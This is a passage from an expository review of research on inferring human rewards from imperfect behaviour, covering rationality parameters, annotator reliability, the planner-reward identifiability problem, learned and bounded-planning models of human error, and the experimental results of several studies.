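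The learner fitted β to a person's responses for four rewards, then used it to infer the fifth. Holding out each reward in turn gave 35 tests. The fitted β did better than β = 1 on demonstrations (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because participants answered them nearly perfectly.

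Seven people is a small sample, and each contributed five of the 35 tests. If the significance tests treated all 35 as independent, the p-values are too low. The default is also a weak baseline, because β = 1 is arbitrary.

In both the simulations and the study, β came from tasks with known rewards, so the results do not show that a learner could infer both β and the reward from demonstrations alone. Ghosal and colleagues say that their method assumes one can "incept" a calibration reward into someone's head. They suggest that a learner could instead fit β while averaging over possible rewards, but they did not test this, or whether β stays the same when people pursue their own goals.

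### Calibration and reliability in larger data sets

Companies that pay people to label data already use a simple form of calibration: they mix in *golden questions*, which have known answers, and check how often each worker gets them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways to model a worker's effort, either with a β between 0 (random answers) and 1 (full commitment) or with a lapse model. Either model could fit a worker who gets 90% of easy golden questions right, but their predictions differ for harder questions.

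Golden questions cost money, and many tasks have none, so *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) estimates each worker's β together with the item scores, using only the workers' comparisons. It fixes the scale by giving the scores a standard size, and lets β be negative for workers who tend to give the wrong answer. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al.) similarly recovers the ratios between trainers' β values without calibration data, provided the trainers have the same rewards.

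Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two sets of real judgements. In the first, 4,091 workers compared two faces at a time and judged which was older, giving about 250,000 judgements. In the second, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, giving about 12,000. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly, based on the people's real ages or the passages' standard reading levels. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, gives each worker a fixed probability of reversing their answer, however large the gap between the two items.

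| Model of the workers | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Same β for everyone (Bradley-Terry) | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| A separate β for each worker | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| A fixed chance of reversal for each worker (Crowd-BT) | 79.17% | 70.02% |

Fitting β for each worker helped only slightly, and least for the faces. The face data set already excluded workers who failed golden questions about pairs with large age gaps, so there was less unreliability to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workers, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model deteriorated sharply, while the models with a separate β for each worker deteriorated much less. The results also provide little evidence for the softmax itself, since Crowd-BT uses a different rule for errors and did slightly better on the passages.

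Preferences, unlike ages and reading levels, usually have no correct answer to check against. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability score for each person who compared language-model answers in the MultiPref data set. Even when it started by assuming that people are 99% reliable, it gave clearly lower scores to some people, whose labels disagreed with the preferences the model was learning. They may have been careless or wanted something different from the majority, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the rewards.

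A single β per person may be too simple. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same annotator may judge some kinds of prompt reliably and others poorly. People also differ in how they respond to changes in the options. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study of choices between reward and effort, some participants switched abruptly once a probability passed a threshold, while others changed gradually. The study fitted a slope to each participant's choices but did not test whether the slopes improved inferences about rewards.

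Much of the work that combines several kinds of feedback still relies on simulated people. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, generates its comparisons by softmax with β set to 5. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* also uses constructed labels. It starts from questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, then marks the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model estimates the probability D that a given preference reflects a bias, and the method sets

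$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Models trained this way chose biased answers less often than models trained without the adjustment.

No positive β could reverse the biased preference in the smoker example, but β can do so here because it depends on which answer the person chose. Suppose the judge assigns β = 0.1 whenever someone prefers the biased answer and β = 1 whenever they prefer the unbiased one. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the learner infers that the unbiased answer is worth 1.6 more. With β = 1 for all the labels, it would infer that the biased answer is worth 1.1 more.

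But a β that depends on the answer no longer describes how a person chooses. If the unbiased answer is worth 1 more, the formula gives a 0.73 probability of choosing it and a 0.48 probability of choosing the other, which add up to more than 1. In effect, the method counts the labels as votes weighted by the judge's opinion of which answers are biased. The inferred reward can therefore be right even when most labels are wrong, but only if the judge can recognise the bias.

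## Can the whole pattern of human error be learned together with the reward?

Fitting β changes how much noise a learner expects, but the learner still assumes that the noise follows a softmax. A more general learner would infer the whole rule that turns wants into actions, along with the reward, from behaviour. It could then discover that someone is short-sighted or overconfident even if no programmer had listed those biases in advance.

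Christiano argues in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even unlimited data would not make this easy. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question or react to any experiment. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano considers this problem wide open.

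The learner can already predict the person perfectly, so more accuracy won't help it identify their mistakes. It can imitate the person, mistakes included, but to do better than they do, it has to know which of their actions were mistakes. The smoker's table shows that they smoke every day and, if asked, say they want to quit. Both entries are correct, and neither is marked as the error. Machine learning usually chooses between models by how well they predict, and here every candidate predicts equally well.

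Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is about right. He doubts this will extend to designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that better cognitive science might show that the question is badly posed, because the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

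### Many planners, many rewards

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They divide a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which takes any reward and returns a policy. A planner is a behavioural model under another name, and it contains all of the person's biases. The learner knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for pairs that satisfy

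$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy π and any reward, some planner returns π when given that reward. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose the walker in the corridor steps right in squares 1 to 4 and stands still at the café in square 5. All of these pairs fit this behavior.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | −1 for every move until the café |
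| Ignores the reward and always returns this policy | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |
| Minimises total reward | +1 for every move until the café |

The top row is the explanation most people would give. Mindermann and Armstrong call the next three pairs *degenerate*, because anyone could construct them for any behaviour by copying the policy into the planner or the reward. The bottom row negates both parts of the top one. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then

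$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

This walker wants to avoid the café but always does the worst thing for themselves. Softmax learners usually rule out such explanations by requiring β to be positive.

Observing the person in new environments can help with potential shaping, but not here, because a planner that ignores the reward can return whatever the person does in each environment. The possible harm is also large. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a program follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst possible regret.

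### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

Most of these pairs look contrived, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might be expected to reject them. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward. A few more symbols turn the policy into the pair whose planner ignores the reward. If p_π is that planner, then

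$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every pair that fits, where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The other two degenerate pairs obey the same limit, so even the simplest pair of all is at most slightly simpler than they are.

Negating both parts of a pair also changes its length by at most c. A small difference could still matter, because a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes a pair about 1,000 times as probable if it is ten bits shorter. But a program that searches for the lowest value is about as long as one that searches for the highest, so there is no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter than its negated version.

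Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large a mistake each action is. In *anchoring*, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the true pair would have to account for that. A pair with a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it needs no such details, since nothing the person does counts as a mistake. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* similarly argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour, so the rest has to come from another source.

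One objection to this conjecture is that although the true pair may be very complex, so is the policy, and every degenerate pair has to contain the policy. If the brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the policy may do the same. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair plus a few symbols, so the true pair would be no longer than they are, even though it includes information that can't be learned from the policy.

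The argument also seems to prove too much, since it would apply equally to physics. One can divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in degenerate ways, for example by writing "laws" that list everything that happens, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to the real laws.

One reply is that physicists mainly want predictions, whereas a learner that already predicts a person perfectly still needs to separate the planner from the reward. Another is that the brain may not contain a reward that it tries to maximise. The shortest program for human behaviour might then have many parts, none of them obviously the goal. Whether simplicity would find the true pair therefore depends partly on how brains work, which the proofs don't settle. The result about negated pairs holds however brains work.

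### How much has to be assumed?

People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must therefore share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from observation. For example, assuming that people tend to get what they want rather than the opposite is enough to exclude the negated pair.

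We still need such assumptions when we use what people say as evidence, because speech is behaviour too. If we believe the smoker's stated wish to quit despite the daily cigarette, we are assuming that the statement is better evidence of what the smoker wants than the smoking is. Under a different planner, the smoker might have said it only to be polite.

Ruling out only the three degenerate pairs would leave similar ones, such as a pair whose planner ignores the reward in half of all situations and takes the highest immediate reward in the rest. A useful assumption therefore has to describe what sensible planning is like, not just list a few absurd cases.

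Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this round. If we could see how she reached her decision, we could tell which reward she has, but only if we knew which process in her brain represented her chance of winning.

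### Learning a planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether fairly weak assumptions would be enough in practice to learn a person's biases together with the reward. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

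Both of Shah and colleagues' methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't rule out the negated pair, so each method adds another. One is given the person's reward in some of the tasks, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

The planner in both methods is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its layers are modeled on the repeated calculation of action values. To match the person's policies, the learner can adjust the network if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards if the network is fixed.

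If the learner knows the rewards behind 7,000 policies, it trains the network on those and then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. If it knows none, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses the network to guess the rewards behind 8,000 policies. It then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together, in the hope that they will stay near this sensible starting point.

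The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties, and sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of planner:

- an optimal one
- a naïve and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, like the gym-goers described earlier
- a myopic one that looked only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident one that exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome
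- an underconfident one that did the reverse.

Each planner had one version with softmax noise and one without. Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally with its inferred reward and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows their results averaged over the six planners.

| Planner the learner uses | People without noise | People with softmax noise |
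|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow a softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners did better overall than either fixed network. Much of that advantage came from adapting to whether the person was noisy, since in each column one of the fixed networks did about as well as the planner learned from a near-optimal start. The planner learned with known rewards gave clearer evidence of learning a bias. For the noisy naïve discounter, it scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the softmax network and 75.8% for the planner learned from a near-optimal start.

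The bottom row shows why Shah and colleagues are cautious. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored 86.9% with known rewards and 88.5% without them. (The main text gives 86.2% instead of 88.5%, but the full results list 86.2% for a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and the rewards.) The exact planner also beat the learned ones for every biased person without noise, although it modelled none of their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network as the planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. However, the exact planner did badly with noisy people, so its advantage depended on assuming roughly the right amount of noise.

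The near-optimal start was essential, because without it the learner that adjusted the network and the rewards together scored only 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour best when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how often each learner predicted the action of an optimal person.

| Learner | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Joint learning without the near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
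| Joint learning with the near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores. Even so, choosing the learner that predicted best would have meant choosing the one with the worst reward, as Christiano feared.

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming specific known biases. Their learners saw each simulated person's complete policy, and each simulated person used the same planner in thousands of tasks. Learners would not have these advantages with real people, who may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

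### Going straight from behaviour to reward

If some rewards are known, a learner may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward from behaviour. After training on 5,000 policies with known rewards, it recovered nearly all the available reward on Shah and colleagues' grids for every kind of simulated person. So the earlier losses came largely from learning a planner and then working backwards from it to the reward, not from a lack of information in the data.

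The method can also learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one simulation, a robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gesture made no progress. The network also worked with demonstrations that consistently reached for the wrong place, provided the right place could be inferred from the wrong one.

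Schwarzer and colleagues prove that this method approaches the best possible inference, given enough data and a network able to represent the answer. But the people it observes later must resemble those in the training data. Suppose that 80% of the daily smokers in the training data value abstaining at 1 more than smoking, and the other 20% value it at 1 less. If the learner knows only that someone smokes daily, it will infer that they value abstaining at 0.6 more than smoking. This is the right average for the training population, but it is wrong for a smoker who values smoking more, and it would be badly wrong in a town where most smokers do.

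Someone also has to supply the known rewards. In the main robot experiments, the simulator supplied 10,000 reward values for each of 1,280 tasks. Reaching for a target needed far less data, but picking up and placing an object did not work well with much less. When the labelled situations left gaps, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places, and a program could exploit this. No simulator can supply rewards for human values, and deciding what a training participant "really" wanted requires a normative assumption.

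### Several people with one reward

Another approach is to observe several people who supposedly want the same thing, and treat their differences as error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani give every demonstrator i a rationality parameter β_i and a personal error ε_i in the reward. With shared weights θ and features f, the demonstrator acts on the reward

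$$r_i(s,a) = (\theta + \varepsilon_i) \cdot f(s,a)$$

and chooses by a softmax over soft values with parameter β_i. The learner estimates all three by maximum likelihood. Each person's data adjusts their own ε_i, while θ follows an average over everyone that gives more weight to people with a higher β_i.

Even setting aside the exchange between β and the scale of the reward, the data do not determine θ. Adding any vector b to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves each person's reward unchanged:

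$$(\theta + b) + (\varepsilon_i - b) = \theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting θ is not unique. The learner could even set the shared reward to zero and explain everything through personal errors. The neural-network version discourages this by penalizing the squared size of the errors. For fixed personal rewards, this penalty is smallest when θ is their average. Identifying the shared reward therefore depends on the assumption that people's errors are small and cancel out.

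A shared bias does not cancel out across people. Suppose three colleagues want to get fitter, and taking the stairs is worth 1 more to each of them than taking the lift. When they reach the lift, they overrate its comfort by 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, so they act as though the stairs were worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 less than the lift.

| | Shared value of the stairs | Personal errors | Sum of squared errors |
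|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | −1.8, −1.5, −1.2 | 6.93 |
| Solution with the smallest penalty | −0.5 | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.18 |

Both solutions fit the behaviour equally well, and the penalty selects the wrong one. Observing more colleagues with the same average bias would only make the learner more certain that they all prefer the lift.

The main simulations could not reveal this problem because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the personal errors in the grid experiments from a distribution with a mean of zero, so the errors cancelled on average. Each data set had 40 paths from each of five demonstrators. Averaged over 121 combinations of noise and error, the policies from their method performed 30.3% better than those from maximum-entropy IRL, which treated all the demonstrators as one. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators had large personal errors but little noise.

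Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of human players with a simulated expert in two Atari games. Their method scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, while the same algorithm without personal parameters scored 755 and 8,182. With only the human recordings, both did very poorly, because the colours and timing differed from the simulator's. The method evidently handled the mixture better, but game scores do not show whether it separated human error from human goals. They examined the inferred reward only in the grids, and they do not guarantee that it will be better than the one ordinary IRL infers.

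### Limits on error instead of a model of error

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the noise model with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Kim and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1.

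Suppose the café is worth 0.6, the library 0.4 and the park 0. One person goes to the café and the library equally often, and so loses 0.1 on average. Another splits their visits equally between the café and the park, and loses 0.3. If the learner is given these losses as upper limits, it can reject a reward that swaps the values of the café and the library, because the second person would then lose 0.4. This works even though neither person reliably makes the best choice. Some rewards that favour the library still fit the limits, such as 0.5 for the library, 0.3 for the café and 0.2 for the park, so the learner would need more demonstrators to rule them out.

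Kim and colleagues prove that enough such demonstrators can identify the rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators must differ in ways that rule out each wrong reward, and the limits must be nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also construct data sets on which maximum-entropy IRL keeps making a large error even with a separate β for each demonstrator, while their method comes arbitrarily close to the right answer. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, which may be a common mistake.

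The limits are themselves a normative assumption, since someone has to say how far each person falls short of what they want. If the limit for the three colleagues is loose enough to allow for their shared bias, the learner will keep the true value of the stairs among its candidates, but it may also keep the opposite preference. If the limit is too strict, the learner will exclude the true value.

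### Testing for a bias

A learner that can intervene may be able to detect some biases that it could not detect by watching alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who learns from experience which option is best, and an observer who sees the person's choices but not the results.

Suppose a diner tries two restaurants, where 80% and 40% of the meals are good, but notices only half of the good meals. The restaurants then seem good 40% and 20% of the time, just as they would to someone with accurate perception in a town where those were the real rates. If both people start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way, their choices always follow the same probabilities, so we can't tell from any number of visits which of them is biased.

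Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Suppose the observer arranges a series of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. A diner without the bias will eventually go elsewhere, but one with a strong confirmation bias will explain the bad meals away and keep returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of such interventions can distinguish the two diners as reliably as the observer wants, provided the diner starts out confident enough in the restaurant. The same test fails for the diner who overlooks good meals, because a bad meal seems equally bad with or without that bias.

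Christiano's table already includes people's reactions to every such intervention, so interventions alone do not solve his problem. The test works because the observer assumes the person is one of two known types and knows how each type would learn from a bad meal. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

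## Do models of limited planning and false belief do better than added noise?

A programmer can write a model of one cause of error, such as a false belief or a short planning horizon, and have the algorithm infer how strongly it affects each person. This assumes more about people than Shah and colleagues' approach, which learns the whole planner from data with neural networks, but it needs far less data. It might also handle cases where the softmax model fails because the action a person takes most often is a mistake.

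### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues modelled people who may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open and may discount the future hyperbolically, like the gym member. These people still choose by softmax, and the learner infers the noise parameter along with their preferences, beliefs and discount rate. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a restaurant can be tempting without being good for the person.

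Suppose a person values a donut at 10 at once and −10 a step later, and a meal at a vegetarian café at −10 at once and 20 a step later. The café is better overall, with a total of 10 against 0. It is five steps from home, and the donut store is three steps along the way. If the person divides each reward by 1 plus its delay, then at home the café is worth 1.19 and the donut 0.5, so they set out for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 5 and the café 1.67. A naïve person goes in, while a sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

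In one of Evans and colleagues' cases, the learner observes a person's choice of lunch three times. The person eats at the donut store twice and once takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store. A softmax learner with no model of temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The richer model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because someone avoiding temptation would take that detour. This probability is higher if the prior allows less noise.

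Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true split could be even. The result shows that people do not simply count meals, but it does not show that they agree on which place the person preferred.

People's explanations of a walk depended on what else they knew. Evans and colleagues told 120 participants that the person knew which restaurants were open, and showed them the person's earlier trips to the café. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer donut store, or a preference for the store the person chose. These explanations were also more probable under the model, because temptation requires a narrow range of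 rewards. The café must be attractive enough for the person to set out for it, but not so attractive that they walk past the donuts.

Modeling more causes of people's mistakes therefore makes the learner less certain as well as less biased. But a learner that models temptation and leaves out false beliefs may still wrongly infer that someone was struggling to resist donuts, when that person was only looking for a noodle shop that had closed. Evans and colleagues also had no independent record of what anyone wanted. They compared their model with observers' opinions, and they list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

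### Misjudged controls

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Suppose someone steers a robot along the corridor without knowing that the left and right buttons are swapped. They want to reach the café on the right, so they press the button for right, and the robot moves left toward the library. A learner that assumes they understand the controls concludes that they want the library.

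Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start with tasks whose rewards the learner knows, and use them to infer how a person thinks the controls work. Their model is a softmax over soft values, but it computes the values with the transition rule the person believes in, T̂, instead of the real one:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\right]$$

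The learner looks for the T̂ that makes the person's actions most probable. It then keeps T̂ fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks.

One known task is not enough to identify what a person believes the buttons do, because the belief that whatever button they pressed would take them straight to the goal could explain everything they did. With several goals, a single belief has to explain all the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people expect each button to do something that one of the available buttons really does. This helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

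In a simulated grid, this two-stage method recovered rewards that ordinary IRL got wrong. Inferring beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so calibration tasks are still needed even when the model includes the cause of an error.

Reddy and colleagues then observed 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The physics that best explained their play was slower than the game's real physics. A program used this inferred physics to assist the players, replacing each key press with the action whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

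This is good evidence that the model captured something useful about the players, but that may not have been a false belief. Players with slow reactions would also act as though the game were slower than it is. A version of the game that waited for each key press could distinguish the two explanations, since slow reactions would no longer matter. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. The study did not test whether the model improved inferences about human players' rewards.

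### Planning a little, then replanning

Someone can know all the rules and still fail to plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of such people and tests it on several tasks. In one, an actor moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so a careless actor can put a gem permanently out of reach.

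The actor in this model searches for a route but considers only a limited number of positions before it starts moving. The number is random, with an average of 38 at the main settings. The actor follows its partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. During the search, it chooses which position s to consider next by a softmax:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\lambda}, \qquad f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

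Here c is the cost of getting to s, h is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and λ controls how random the search is. If h ignores locked doors, the actor may use up a key on the door nearest the gem and then find another locked door behind it.

The model still uses a softmax, but applies it to what the actor considers instead of to each move. This makes a long series of mistakes more plausible. Suppose an actor takes six steps in the wrong direction. If each step is a separate error with probability 0.1, the probability of all six is one in a million. If all six follow from one bad plan, and the actor makes such a plan one time in ten, the probability is 0.1.

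The learner can't list every plan the actor might have made, so it works with a sample. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the method Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS:

1. Create several simulated actors for each possible goal. The main tests used ten per goal.
2. Each time the real actor moves, move every simulated actor too. Any whose plan has run out searches for an extension.
3. Multiply each simulated actor's weight by the probability of the new observation if the real actor were in the same position. A small allowance for faulty observations keeps one wrong prediction from reducing a weight to zero.
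4. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total. The result is the probability of that goal.
5. If a few simulated actors have most of the weight, replace the unsuccessful ones with copies of the successful ones. The program can also give some of them new goals, or new plans from the point where they diverged from the real actor.

Suppose goals A and B are equally probable at first, and the observed next move matches the simulated move of eight of the ten actors with goal A and two of the ten with goal B. If a match makes the observation 20 times as probable as a mismatch, the total weight is 162 for A (8 × 20 + 2) and 48 for B (2 × 20 + 8), so the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.77.

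This saves a lot of computation, because SIPS plans only from positions that its simulated actors reach. The softmax baseline, a version of Bayesian IRL, first computes action values throughout the environment for every goal. The table shows how often each method's most probable goal was correct three quarters of the way along a path, and the method's average computing time per step. In the last column, the softmax learner was given the test paths in advance and could concentrate its calculations on the states in them.

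| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner (SIPS) | Softmax | Softmax, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Collecting a gem | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS is clearly faster in the three larger tasks, but its advantage in accuracy is less clear. In the gem and server tasks, the ordinary softmax learner did no better than guessing because its value calculations had not converged, so these results are weak evidence about its model of error. The method in the last column largely avoids that problem, though no one could use it on an actor in real time. With that method, the softmax learner chose the right goal more often than SIPS in all four tasks, even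 though the test favored SIPS because the suboptimal paths came from its own model of the actor, with the same settings.

A quarter of the way along the path, SIPS beat the better-informed softmax learner in every task except the attack on the servers. It was also more confident, eventually giving the true goal in the word task an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the softmax learner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to placing the randomness in planning, but the softmax settings probably contributed. With the default goal reward of 1, discount factor of 0.9 and β of 1, a move towards the goal is at most 1.21 times as probable as a reversible move away from it, so each move is weak evidence. A higher β would have made the softmax learner more confident.

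### Goals inferred from failed attempts

The strongest evidence for modelling the plan comes from failed attempts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. SIPS's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the better-informed softmax learner. In one failed attempt, the actor used its first key on a door in front of the blue gem, although it needed two more keys to reach the gem, and SIPS inferred that the blue gem was its goal.

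Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model and tested it on more people. In one of their mazes, the actor uses its key to unlock a door on the way to the red gem and then cannot get through a second door. Human observers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that point a softmax learner assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key, because an actor that plans all the way to the red gem would be unlikely to waste the key.

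Alanqary and colleagues also modelled actors that may temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, or lapse by making a random wrong move with a fixed probability. Goal confusion matters in the word task, where an actor trying to spell "pear" may stack the letters as "paer". People see a misspelling, but a softmax learner favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

The full model's correlation with observers' average judgements was 0.87 in the gem task (18 observers) and 0.86 in the word task (27 observers), the highest of the models compared. But the softmax did slightly better in the gem task when the actor made only a few wrong moves and then corrected them. It also did well on planning mistakes in the word task, probably because the actor could undo them in one or two moves. The softmax seems to account well enough for brief slips, but not for commitment to a bad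 plan.

As in Baker and colleagues' mazes, the experimenters designed the paths, so the results do not show how often people make such mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a small test of SIPS on real paths from five people. It identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task. They did not report how the softmax learner did on the same paths.

A more detailed model makes more assumptions that can be wrong. SIPS assumes a rough distance estimate h that guides the actor's search, and the main danger is assuming more foresight than the actor has. In the word task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the actors used a cruder estimate than SIPS assumed, although part of the fall was due to their more random behaviour. In the gem task, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the actors used a better estimate than SIPS assumed.

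The causes of error can also be hard to tell apart. "Paer" might be a misspelling or a slip of the hand. Alanqary and colleagues designed each path to favour one explanation, but in the word task participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time, though they still judged goals well. A learner may not need to identify the cause of a mistake if every possible cause implies the same goal, but the donut store shows that this is often not the case.

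### Inferring how far someone plans

People differ in how far ahead they plan, and the same person may plan further when there is more time. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much planning an agent does, its *search budget*, from its behaviour. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star is harder to find, although no further away, the agent goes to the blue star instead. A softmax over true values cannot explain the change, because the two situations differ only in how much searching they require.

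The model averages over the possible budgets b:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

A search with a budget of 20 produces the results for budgets 1 to 19 along the way, so the learner doesn't have to run a separate search for each budget, which would be slow. Evaluating all 20 takes little more computation than evaluating the largest.

Jacob and colleagues tested the budget model in three settings. In simulated mazes, it predicted the next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because guessing at random among the four directions would score 25% and the simulated agents followed the budget model exactly. The model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, which matter most for reward learning. The agents still chose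 by softmax over the values they found by searching.

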